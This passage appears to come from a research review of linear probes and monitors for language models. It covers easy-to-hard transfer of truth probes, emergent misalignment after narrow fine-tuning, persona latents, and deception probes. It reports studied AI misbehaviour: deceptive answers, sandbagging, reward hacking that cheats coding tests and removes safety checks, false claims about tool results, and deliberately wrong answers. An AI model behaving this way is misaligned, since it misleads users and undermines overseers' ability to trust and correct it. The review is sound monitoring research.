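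The signal was present in five-city counting, so either the two-city probe may have missed a shared direction, or the model may use a separate direction for counting. Only a probe trained on multiple domains, together with a held-out test, could distinguish these possibilities. Poulis and colleagues trained each probe on a single task, so their results can't show which explanation is correct.

All of the results can be explained without subject-specific directions. If the model had a direction for arithmetic that carried no information about geography, the probe trained on one-step sums would have scored about 0.50 on cities.

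Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that harder statements were also longer. Length alone is a poor explanation for the weaker signal in counting, because lengthening the statement from three cities to five made little difference to the signal. Length could still contribute to the failure of transfer, which they report for five cities but not for three.

A more serious limitation is that Poulis and colleagues probed only the last token. A model might represent the count at an earlier token, or in a form no linear probe can use. The models also had to finish the calculation while reading, whereas current models can write out intermediate steps. The researchers didn't check whether the models could answer the questions correctly, so a weak signal may only mean a model couldn't do the task. Transfer to the counting tasks was poor in all four models, but none had more than 9 billion parameters,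 and a larger model might count five cities as easily as these models check two.

### Negation and the choice of layer

Probes can fail even on the step from F0 to F1, which adds only the word "not". In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on F0 scored close to 0 on F1, the same reversal that Vicidomini found in a small Qwen model. From the middle layers on, the probes ranked the negated statements correctly.

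In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler had proposed that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. One direction, G, separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The other, P, does so for affirmative statements but gives reversed scores for negated ones. In simplified form, the activation is

h = t G + t p P + other information,

where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones.

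A probe trained by simple averaging on affirmative statements learns G + P. If G and P are at right angles, the difference between its average scores for true and false negated statements is proportional to

|G|² − |P|².

The probe therefore works on negated statements when G is stronger, fails when the two are equal, and reverses the ranking when P is stronger.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained. At layer 7, P explained about 38% and G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, G explained more than P, and P's share then declined. The formula predicts a reversed ranking at layer 7 and a correct one at later layers, which matches what Poulis and colleagues observed. They conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing, not a general property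 of how models represent truth.

The choice of layer may also affect comparisons between models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, researchers trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes scored above chance on no topics in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, on four in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, and on all six in the chat version of the 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they probed the 8-billion-parameter model at layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong, so using a later layer might have narrowed the difference.

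A developer who chooses a layer only by a probe's accuracy on simple affirmative statements could make the same mistake. At layer 4, F0 probes were nearly perfect on their own task but got negated statements backwards.

### Alice and Bob

Mallen and colleagues found much better transfer from easy to hard questions. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. For addition, Bob's rule was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They trained probes to predict the right answers to Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. To succeed, a probe had to predict the right answer to harder questions even when the model's output was wrong.

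There were 12 datasets and eight base models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Fine-tuning each model on each dataset separately produced 96 models. Mallen and colleagues called the easiest quarter of each dataset easy and the hardest quarter hard, but the measure of difficulty varied:

| Questions | Harder means |
|---|---|
| Facts about cities | a smaller population |
| Authors of books | fewer ratings on the website Goodreads |
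| Arithmetic | larger numbers |
| Science, sentiment and inference | worse predictions by a family of language models |

They measured success by the share of a performance gap that the probe recovered:

recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in his own prompts. On hard questions, the ceiling averaged 0.87 and the floor averaged 0.53. The best method trained on Alice's easy questions had an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering 75% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. When the training and test data both included questions of all difficulties, the same method recovered 89%.

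This method gives the probe the activations for both possible answers to a question. Ordinary logistic regression recovered 68% and the difference of means 69%. Results also varied between datasets. The best method recovered 92% for classifying the sentiment of reviews, but 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions.

Probes from middle layers were the most reliable. Some probes from later layers predicted what the model was about to say instead of the truth. To avoid this, Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best performance on the training data.

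They also built a detector without any examples of wrong answers. They fitted it to the probes' normal outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, and it flagged unusual patterns. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.95. However, a detector based on easy questions might flag all hard questions, including those the model answers honestly. The AUROC shows that Bob's answers looked more unusual than Alice's, but a developer would still have to set a threshold that doesn't flag both.

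### Why the two studies differ

The hard questions in the Alice and Bob experiment weren't much harder for the models. The ceiling was 0.87 on hard questions and 0.89 on questions of all difficulties, and city population didn't predict how well the models did. Harder items weakened the signal far more in the experiments by Poulis and colleagues, where the score of a probe trained on the same task fell from almost 1.0 for two cities to 0.82 for five.

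Errors in a probe's direction matter more when the signal is weaker, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. If scores are normally distributed, Mallen and colleagues' best probe kept about 72% of the sensitivity (d′) available on hard questions, while the probe for two-city counting had only 19% of the sensitivity of a probe trained on five cities. If noise is equal in all directions, these figures correspond to angles of about 44° and 79° from the best direction.

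The type of difficulty probably matters more. Adding larger numbers or recalling a smaller city takes the same kind of operation as the easy version. Going from two cities to five adds an operation, because the model then has to count. The training data for a two-city probe may include no activations in which a count determines whether the statement is true.

The studies also differ in fine-tuning. Mallen and colleagues trained each model to judge the same kind of question they later probed, and the model had to give its judgment immediately. In most of their tests, Poulis and colleagues used models with no special training for the task, and without an instruction, nothing required the models to work out whether a statement was true. Fine-tuning those models on the counting tasks would show whether training makes the signal stronger, easier to transfer, or both.

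### Easy training data before and since

The hope that easy data might be enough has support from work on training models to answer questions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared easy and hard training data on the same hard test questions. They used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, with difficulty measured by school grade, expert ratings, reasoning steps and other criteria. The measure of success was

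recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained),

where each term is accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, hard data or none. Easy data usually recovered 70% to 100% of the benefit of hard data.

One method was a linear probe that scored each possible answer to a multiple-choice question and picked the highest. This is close to a monitor that judges whether supplied answers are true. The probe experiments also showed a practical advantage of easy data, which is cheaper to label and contains fewer mistakes. Assuming people mislabel hard questions twice as often as easy ones, easy data became the better choice for college-level science once about 10% of its labels were wrong.

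The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. With examples in the prompt, eighth-grade questions (for ages 13 or so) recovered 74% of the benefit on college questions, and third-grade questions (for ages 8 or so) recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, perhaps through a representation of truth that doesn't depend on difficulty. They couldn't rule out that the models had seen the test questions before.

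Later results are less consistent. Kordi and colleagues divided each of their datasets into ten groups by how hard language models found the questions, then fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time. Training transferred best to neighbouring groups and less well to distant ones, sometimes leaving a model worse than before. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters scored 54.1% on numerical MATH problems after reinforcement learning on the easier GSM8K, compared with at most 51.2% after training on MATH itself. A model with 0.5 billion parameters did worse with GSM8K, scoring 16.3% compared with up to 22.1% after training on MATH.

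These two experiments fine-tuned the model to produce correct answers, whereas a probe only has to recognise them. Kordi and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that score answers generalised from easy to hard problems, but models that write answers didn't necessarily. Poor transfer after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a probe will fail.

The transfer tests in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* more closely resemble monitoring. The researchers trained probes on simple statements about topics such as animals, inventors and chemical symbols. They then tested the probes on MMLU, which covers 57 school, university and professional subjects, using one right and one wrong answer per question. The probes performed above chance and generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

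This result complicates the standard control for a failed transfer, which is to train a probe on the hard task itself to measure how much information is there. Such a probe can underestimate the information if its training data is small, noisy or full of irrelevant variation. Poulis and colleagues had only 700 training equations for three-step arithmetic, and each activation had 4,096 numbers, so their score of 0.59 may underestimate the signal at that layer.

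MMLU questions are harder mainly because they require specialised knowledge, and many need little calculation. Together with the results for small cities and college science, this suggests that probes work better on questions that require obscure knowledge than on questions that require extra steps the model doesn't write out. But the studies also differ in models, prompts and probes, and nobody has yet compared the two kinds of difficulty directly.

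### Difficulty as a signal

Models represent how hard a problem is, and a probe trained to detect errors can pick up difficulty instead of correctness. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict problem difficulty. For American mathematics competition problems, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty based on human performance. For GSM8K, the best correlation was 0.58, with difficulty based on language models' performance.

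Larger models had somewhat clearer signals for difficulty. The relationship was roughly

1 − ρ = C N^−α,

where ρ is the correlation, N is the number of parameters and C is a constant. For the competition problems α was 0.045, so a model ten times as large would have a gap to perfect correlation about 10% smaller.

*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe trained on olympiad-style problems correctly assigned GSM8K a lower difficulty. A difficulty signal can therefore carry over between datasets.

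A probe for mistakes that relied on problem difficulty would do little better than guessing on a test set where every problem is equally hard, even if the model had a good signal for correctness. The result would look like a truth direction failing on hard problems.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) examines this problem in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. For solutions generated by one such model, DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of the other attempts at a problem was enough alone to predict an attempt's result with an AUROC of 0.873, which is within the range of published probe scores. The researchers also tested a probe on solutions by a smaller model, which had attempted each of 128 MATH problems 256 times, so they could hold difficulty fixed by comparing attempts at the same problem. They conclude that linear probes detect information about the problem,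 which fades as the model writes, and not whether the current attempt will succeed.

Lugoloobi and Russell also examined how the signals behind the competition and GSM8K probes changed as one model improved. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on a MATH test set from 64.7% to 76.2%, and trained new difficulty probes at every saved step. The signal for human difficulty stayed stable or grew stronger. The signal for difficulty ratings derived from language models weakened in most early and middle layers, by as much as half.

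The researchers suggest that training reinforces the human measure because it is more stable. However, the two measures came from different sets of problems, which may explain the contrast. The main analysis also covers only one small model and one training run. Because the researchers retrained the probes each time, the analysis doesn't show whether an old probe would have kept working. It shows that a model can become more skilled without losing a general signal such as difficulty, but this is a result about difficulty rather than truth.

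### Mathematics and reasoning models

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes on MATH and tested them on GSM8K, which contains easier mathematics problems. The reverse order would seem to offer a simple test of easy-to-hard transfer. The probes used the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Bakker and Louizos averaged the results over four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

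| Probe trained on MATH | Tested on MATH | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Standard linear probe | 0.779 | 0.630 |
| Anchored probe | 0.818 | 0.753 |
| Anchored probe from another model | 0.780 | 0.705 |

The standard probe's score fell by 0.15 when it was tested on easier problems. Greater difficulty can't explain that drop, so something else about the datasets must matter, such as the style of the problems or the kinds of mistakes models make on them. A drop of the same size from GSM8K to MATH therefore wouldn't be clear evidence of a difficulty effect.

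The anchored probe doesn't read activations directly. Bakker and Louizos combined the activations from all layers and calculated the angle between each new example u and 300 reference examples v:

angle = arccos(u·v / (|u| |v|)).

The probe used these 300 angles. It performed better on GSM8K than the standard probe, so the activations contained a useful signal that the standard probe did not capture. The standard probe used only one layer, so the improvement may come from the extra layers as well as the angles.

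More complicated probes don't always transfer better. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) describes detectors that follow a probe's score as the model reasons, and tests them across GSM8K and MATH in seven models. In the five Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 models, detectors trained without data from the test dataset did no better than a single reading of the score, and on GSM8K they did substantially worse. The detectors had performed better than a single reading in an earlier draft, where the researchers used the test dataset for cross-validation and kept the best of three classifiers. In Gemma-4 31B, a newer model whose basic probe was weak, following the score helped on both datasets.

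That work also shows why older benchmarks are becoming less useful for testing monitors. When the researchers held out one category of MATH problems at a time, the more accurate models made as few as six to eight mistakes in the held-out category. With so few mistakes, even a large change in a probe's performance can be due to chance.

Some internal signals transfer from easy problems to hard ones. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), probes trained on GSM8K reached accuracies above 0.85 on both MATH and MMLU. But these probes appear to identify which step of its reasoning the model has reached, rather than whether that step is correct, so a monitor for errors would need more than this signal.

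*Reasoning Theater* (2026) tests a larger jump in difficulty. The researchers trained probes to pick one of four answer options on MMLU, then applied them to GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 very hard science questions. Probe accuracy was 67.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, compared with 25% for guessing. Further training on 19 GPQA questions made almost no difference. The results show that transfer is possible, but 19 questions are too few to show how well a probe trained fully on GPQA would do, so we don't know how much information the MMLU probes missed.

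Arithmetic was a less reliable source of training data for probes in a more varied set of tests than in the experiments with cities. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports how well probes that distinguish successful from failed states transferred across 600 pairs of tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes from the three arithmetic tasks transferred worst, and two of those tasks, GSM8K and multistep arithmetic, were the hardest to transfer to. The arithmetic probes worked better on one another's tasks than on other kinds of reasoning, so some of the signal seems specific to arithmetic. However, these were also the only tasks with numerical answers, so the answer format may be responsible.

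Probes trained on hard problems can still perform only slightly better than a classifier that uses the text alone. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained and tested probes on hard mathematics, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The probes predicted whether a long solution had ended in the right answer with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked.

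To find out which errors the probes missed, the researchers restarted the model from many points in each failed solution. In some failures, the model could still have reached the right answer from every point tested. In others, it had a reasonable chance until one step made success very unlikely, or it had almost no chance from the start. At a threshold of 0.5, the larger model's probe missed 47% of the failures that were recoverable throughout, 81% of those ruined by a single step, and about the same share of those with almost no chance from the start.

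A possible reason is that the model is more confident after committing to a wrong line of reasoning than when it could still get the answer right or wrong. But a second probe that read the same activations scored the ruined attempts lower than the recoverable ones. Subhnil and colleagues had changed its labels and several other parts of its training, so they can't tell which change was responsible. The activations contained information that distinguished ruined attempts from recoverable ones, but the first probe hadn't learned to use it, even though that probe was trained on problems as hard as the test problems.

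## Fine-tuning in one domain that changes behaviour in others

Probes show which signals a model's activations contain, but not whether its behaviour in different domains depends on the same signals. Fine-tuning tests this more directly. If a model had separate mechanisms for good conduct in programming and in medical advice, teaching it to write bad code should not affect its medical advice. If the advice gets worse too, training must have changed something that both domains use.

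Fine-tuning in one domain could change behaviour in others by eroding the model's earlier safety training, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes, or by making the model less competent at everything. These changes therefore need not come from a signal for deception that the domains share.

### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with replies containing security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. Afterwards, the model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

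Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned by this measure, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

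Of the two control models, one was trained on secure code for the same requests. The other was trained on the same insecure replies, but the users in its data had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned. Since the second control used the same code, Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on what the code implies about the assistant's intentions.

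Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the second control with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they worded the questions like the training prompts, with a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of answers were misaligned.

The original effect also does not appear in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently across repeated training runs in only 2 of 12 open models.

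### One direction for several fine-tuned models

If different kinds of narrow training change the same representation, a direction found in one misaligned model's activations should have the same effect in another model. Anna Soligo and colleagues tested this in 2025 on fine-tuned versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They calculated the difference between a model's mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers, then removed this direction from the activations as the model ran.

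Nadaf reports that removing the direction at every layer reduced misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it at a single layer reduced them to 4%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment. Directions extracted separately from the different models had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers.

In the earlier worked example, with shared strength a and domain-bound strength b, the cosine between two domains' directions is

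a² / (a² + b²).

A value of 0.8 means that the shared part is twice as strong as the domain-specific part. This is much better evidence for a common mechanism than the near-perpendicular truth probes, although all the models started from the same chat model.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the datasets were also too similar, since they all consisted of advice. They compared a wider range of datasets in two 32-billion-parameter models. Some of their data expressed the same content in a different format, for example by turning bad medical advice into a Python function that returns it.

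| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

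The directions for medical advice and aesthetic preferences were very similar, although the subjects have little in common. Rewriting the medical advice as code moved its direction further than changing the subject did. Much of the apparent difference between domains here is therefore due to format.

Low cosines alone can mislead, as they did for truth probes, so Li and colleagues also removed directions from the Olmo model that had been trained on medical advice. Removing the model's own medical direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction increased them to 15.28%. The insecure-code direction is nearly perpendicular to the medical one, so removing it should leave the medical one almost intact. That explains why misalignment didn't fall, but not why it more than tripled. Removing random directions would show whether the increase is specific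 to insecure code.

Nadaf looked for a shared structure in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. For each of four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code), Nadaf kept the four main directions in which the two readings differed. The domains' sets of directions overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random sets.

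Removing this structure from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random set of the same size left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the procedure may have removed its ability to represent a bad adviser at all. Removing the structure after fine-tuning reduced misalignment by only 36%.

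Code overlapped with the other domains in Nadaf's experiment but hardly at all in Li and colleagues' experiment. Both results can be right. Nadaf applied the same contrast between reckless and cautious speakers in every domain, which would encourage overlap. A model could have a shared representation of recklessness and still learn to write insecure code largely through other changes.

### Persona latents

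*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what the shared element might be. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad answers in eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Every set of bad answers caused broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions didn't. The bad answers had about the same effect on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so erosion of safety training can't fully explain the misalignment.

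They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to compare the model's activations on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning. They selected the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most and steered the original model with each one. Ten latents stood out for producing misaligned answers while keeping the model coherent. Subtracting their directions from misaligned models made those models behave better.

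The strongest of the ten latents was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on attempts to get around a model's safeguards by having it play a role. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice in any field strengthens the characters who would give it. The misbehaviour would then spread to other fields because those characters also behave badly in other ways.

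In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar latents for sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Steering a model with a single latent made up to 62% of its answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these latents, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

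The persona account leaves some of the variation between prompts unexplained. Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to the data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each combination, so results for individual prompts are probably harder to predict. On a similar set of prompts, distance had no consistent relationship with harmfulness in models that were told to be evil, so fine-tuned models don't behave as if they were playing a villain everywhere.

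### Task, subject and difficulty

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful answers in one combination of subject (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarisation), then tested them on all twelve combinations. Misalignment spread fairly evenly across subjects but less evenly across tasks, and was usually strongest when the test task matched the training task. Truth probes on supplied text similarly transferred better to a new subject than to a new kind of judgement.

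Askin and colleagues also tested the effect of difficulty, using a small model trained from scratch on artificial data with five domains and six tasks. Each task had two acceptable answers. In one task, these were the last and first items in a sequence. They first trained the model to prefer one answer everywhere, then trained it to prefer the other in a single domain. The new preference spread further to other domains on tasks the model had originally learned well. This pattern weakened but remained after they controlled for how strongly the model had changed in the training domain.

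Askin and colleagues suggest that models use computations shared across domains for tasks they have learned well, and more domain-specific computations for tasks they have learned poorly. This would contradict the premise that representations become more specialised as skill improves, but it would still make models harder to monitor on tasks near the limit of their ability. The experiment used only six tasks and no harmful content, so it can't establish either point for large language models.

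Models also differ greatly in how much they change. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out test items from the same domain as the training data. They measured the change in each as

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time. The average shift ranged from 0.565 in a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. Their fine-tuning method reached only part of the Qwen model's unusual architecture, which may explain its resistance. The Ministral model also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, so some of its shift may reflect lower competence.

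### Misbehaviour that stays in one context

If models learn bad behaviour in a general form, it should be hard to teach them a narrow version. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites Soligo and colleagues (2026) as reporting that the general form is easier to reach. Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that one would teach the advice equally well with less harm in other domains. None made a meaningful difference, though they tried this with only one model and one dataset.

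Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained poison, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a prompt about being bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

GPT-4o showed the same pattern when it was fine-tuned on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under normal conditions, but 22.3% of the time when a prompt told it to write its answer inside a Python template. Further training on good behaviour greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

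In these models, the misbehaviour depends on context, but its content is still broad. For example, it extends to a bored person on a fishing trip who hasn't asked for a recipe. The model may have learned to activate a general tendency whenever it detects fish or code, and a monitor that reads this tendency could still catch it. Or the model may have learned a separate version for each context. Dubiński and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results fit both possibilities. In either case, a developer who tested the model only on ordinary questions would have missed the misbehaviour.

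### From ill intent to deception in expert work

A shared tendency to misbehave would help a monitor detect accounting fraud only if the model drew on that tendency when committing the fraud. Wang and colleagues come closest to checking this in their experiments with reward hacking, in which a model cheats on the test of its work instead of doing the task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tests. The model scored 0% for misalignment on their main test, but it became more likely to claim results from tools it couldn't use and to remove safety checks.

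The toxic persona latent was more active in this model than in one trained on honest code. But adding its direction to the original GPT-4o didn't increase false claims about tools. Adding the direction of a different latent, which is active on conversations where one character lies to another, did increase them. So deception about work seems to rely at least partly on something other than the toxic persona.

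Domingues and colleagues found a similar separation in behaviour. A model's score on the eight standard questions accounted for 79% of the variation in its hostility to humans, but only 28% of the variation in deception. Gemma-4-31B had an average shift of 0.079 across all eight behaviours, but its shift in deception was 0.425. A shift of that size would raise a starting rate of 60% to 77%. Models fine-tuned on bad mathematics averaged zero on the standard questions, but their deception shifted by 0.31.

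*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured honesty separately from general misalignment in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Fine-tuning raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding an honesty direction from the original model raised the honesty score to 79.4%. The direction therefore still worked after fine-tuning, which is encouraging for monitors, but adding it cut the rate of misaligned answers by less than half, to 24.2%.

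The standard questions are also very unlike expert work. They include asking the model what it would wish for, how to make money quickly and what to do when bored. A harmful answer to these questions is usually obvious, but a concealed loss in a set of accounts might appear in otherwise careful and polite work.

Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent's average increase over the 44 prompts separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. It rose even when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared, so it could warn a developer that fine-tuning has gone wrong. But a monitor also has to distinguish individual answers. The misaligned model that Nadaf studied gave no misaligned answers on 25 of 83 groups of questions, so a signal that stayed high throughout would also flag its harmless answers.

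## Deception and misuse monitors tested outside their training data

A monitor has to pick out individual deceptive answers, often in material unlike its training data. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether a probe trained on trivial lies could do this. Many later experiments reuse their method or data.

### From instructed lies to insider trading

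The probe was trained on simple factual statements, presented to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as if the model had written them. Each statement appeared twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one, and the probe learned to tell the two cases apart. The statements were cut off before the end, as in "The blue whale is the", so the probe couldn't rely on whether they were true and had to use whatever the instruction had changed in the model's activations.

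The researchers then tested the probe on role-played deception, on a simulated trader that hides its insider trading from its boss, and on sandbagging. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold where 1% of ordinary chat replies would trigger an alarm.

That share was too high, at least for role-playing. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe averages its scores over a whole reply. With a threshold based on whole replies, the probe caught 73.2% of the role-played deception instead of 96%.

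Even so, a probe trained on one-line facts usually scored deceptive behaviour higher than honest behaviour in long trading scenarios. This would be very unlikely if each of the model's directions for deception worked in only one domain. But the probe may respond to something broader than deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe in the same way on Gemma-2-9B and found that it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

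### Smaller models and other kinds of lie

A cross-dataset test in August 2026 gave much worse results on five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It used probes trained separately on each of Apollo's role-playing, insider-trading and sandbagging datasets. Average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 over the 30 transfers to a different dataset. In all five models, probes trained on role-playing tended to rank sandbagging examples below honest ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. Without those five results, the average was still only about 0.52.

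The 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote all the responses in this test, and the small models only read them. The label "deceptive" therefore describes what the large model did, and a small model reading the text may have no deceptive intent for a probe to find. The test measures how well a probe can recognise deceptive text from the activations of a model that didn't write it.

The datasets also differed in format, from free dialogue in role-playing to multiple-choice answers in sandbagging. The sandbagging probes scored at least 0.99 on their own dataset even in the 1-billion-parameter model, which suggests that they relied partly on some superficial cue.

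The choice of layer may explain some of the reversal. The August test read activations a little over a quarter of the way through each model. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging scored 0.157 at that depth. Yoo and Skapars got 0.606 with the same model and datasets at layer 15 of 32. Neither score would be useful in a monitor, but the difference shows that a ranking can be reversed at one layer without being reversed throughout the model.

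Small models may also be harder to monitor. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors, two of them activation probes, on instructed lies about trivia in 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. All four tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. One would expect the opposite if signals for lying split up as models improve, though the test covered only lies that a prompt asked for. Larger size also doesn't guarantee that probes transfer to new data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters scored above 0.96 on clean data but much lower when the data changed.

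In most of these tests, several things change at once. In 2025, Kirch and colleagues separated the effect of changing the domain from the effect of changing how the training responses were produced. Natural examples of deception are rare, so developers often train on text written by another model, or by the monitored model under instruction. Across eight behaviours, training on such text affected some probes much more than others, but a change of domain generally reduced performance more. Deception probes had the largest drop in AUROC when the domain changed. When natural examples from the target domain are unavailable, Kirch and colleagues recommend artificial examples from that domain over natural ones from another.

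Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, facts, layers and tokens used, then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. In Gemma-2-9B, the instructions accounted for 70.6% and the facts for 2.5%, although the facts came from a dozen datasets with different subjects and sentence structures. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%.

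The results therefore depended heavily on whether the instruction asked for a white lie, a forgery or a partial truth, and little on whether the training statements were about animals or history. These percentages depend on how widely each factor varied, and the instructions covered many kinds of deception while the facts were all short statements. Kirch and colleagues changed the domain between training and testing, whereas here only the subject of the training facts changed, so the two findings are compatible. A developer can't expect to fix a deception probe by adding facts about more subjects if the training lies are all of the same kind.

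### What counts as an example of deception

Low scores could also come from bad labels. Smith and colleagues give several cases in which a researcher would probably label a model's statement a lie even though the model didn't intend it as one.

In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who had covered up a security breach and had to answer the president. It denied the breach, but it also wrote stage directions describing the agent's posture and steady voice. When asked who would likely write prompts like those in this benchmark, it often suggested an AI safety researcher. If the model treats the exchange as fiction, it may not intend to deceive anyone.

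In another case, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini continued to identify as Qwen under ordinary questioning, so the prompt may have changed what it believed. In a third test, models received a biology question with a warning that the right answer would help the user build a weapon. Gemma 3 gave a wrong answer, then said it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to admit this.

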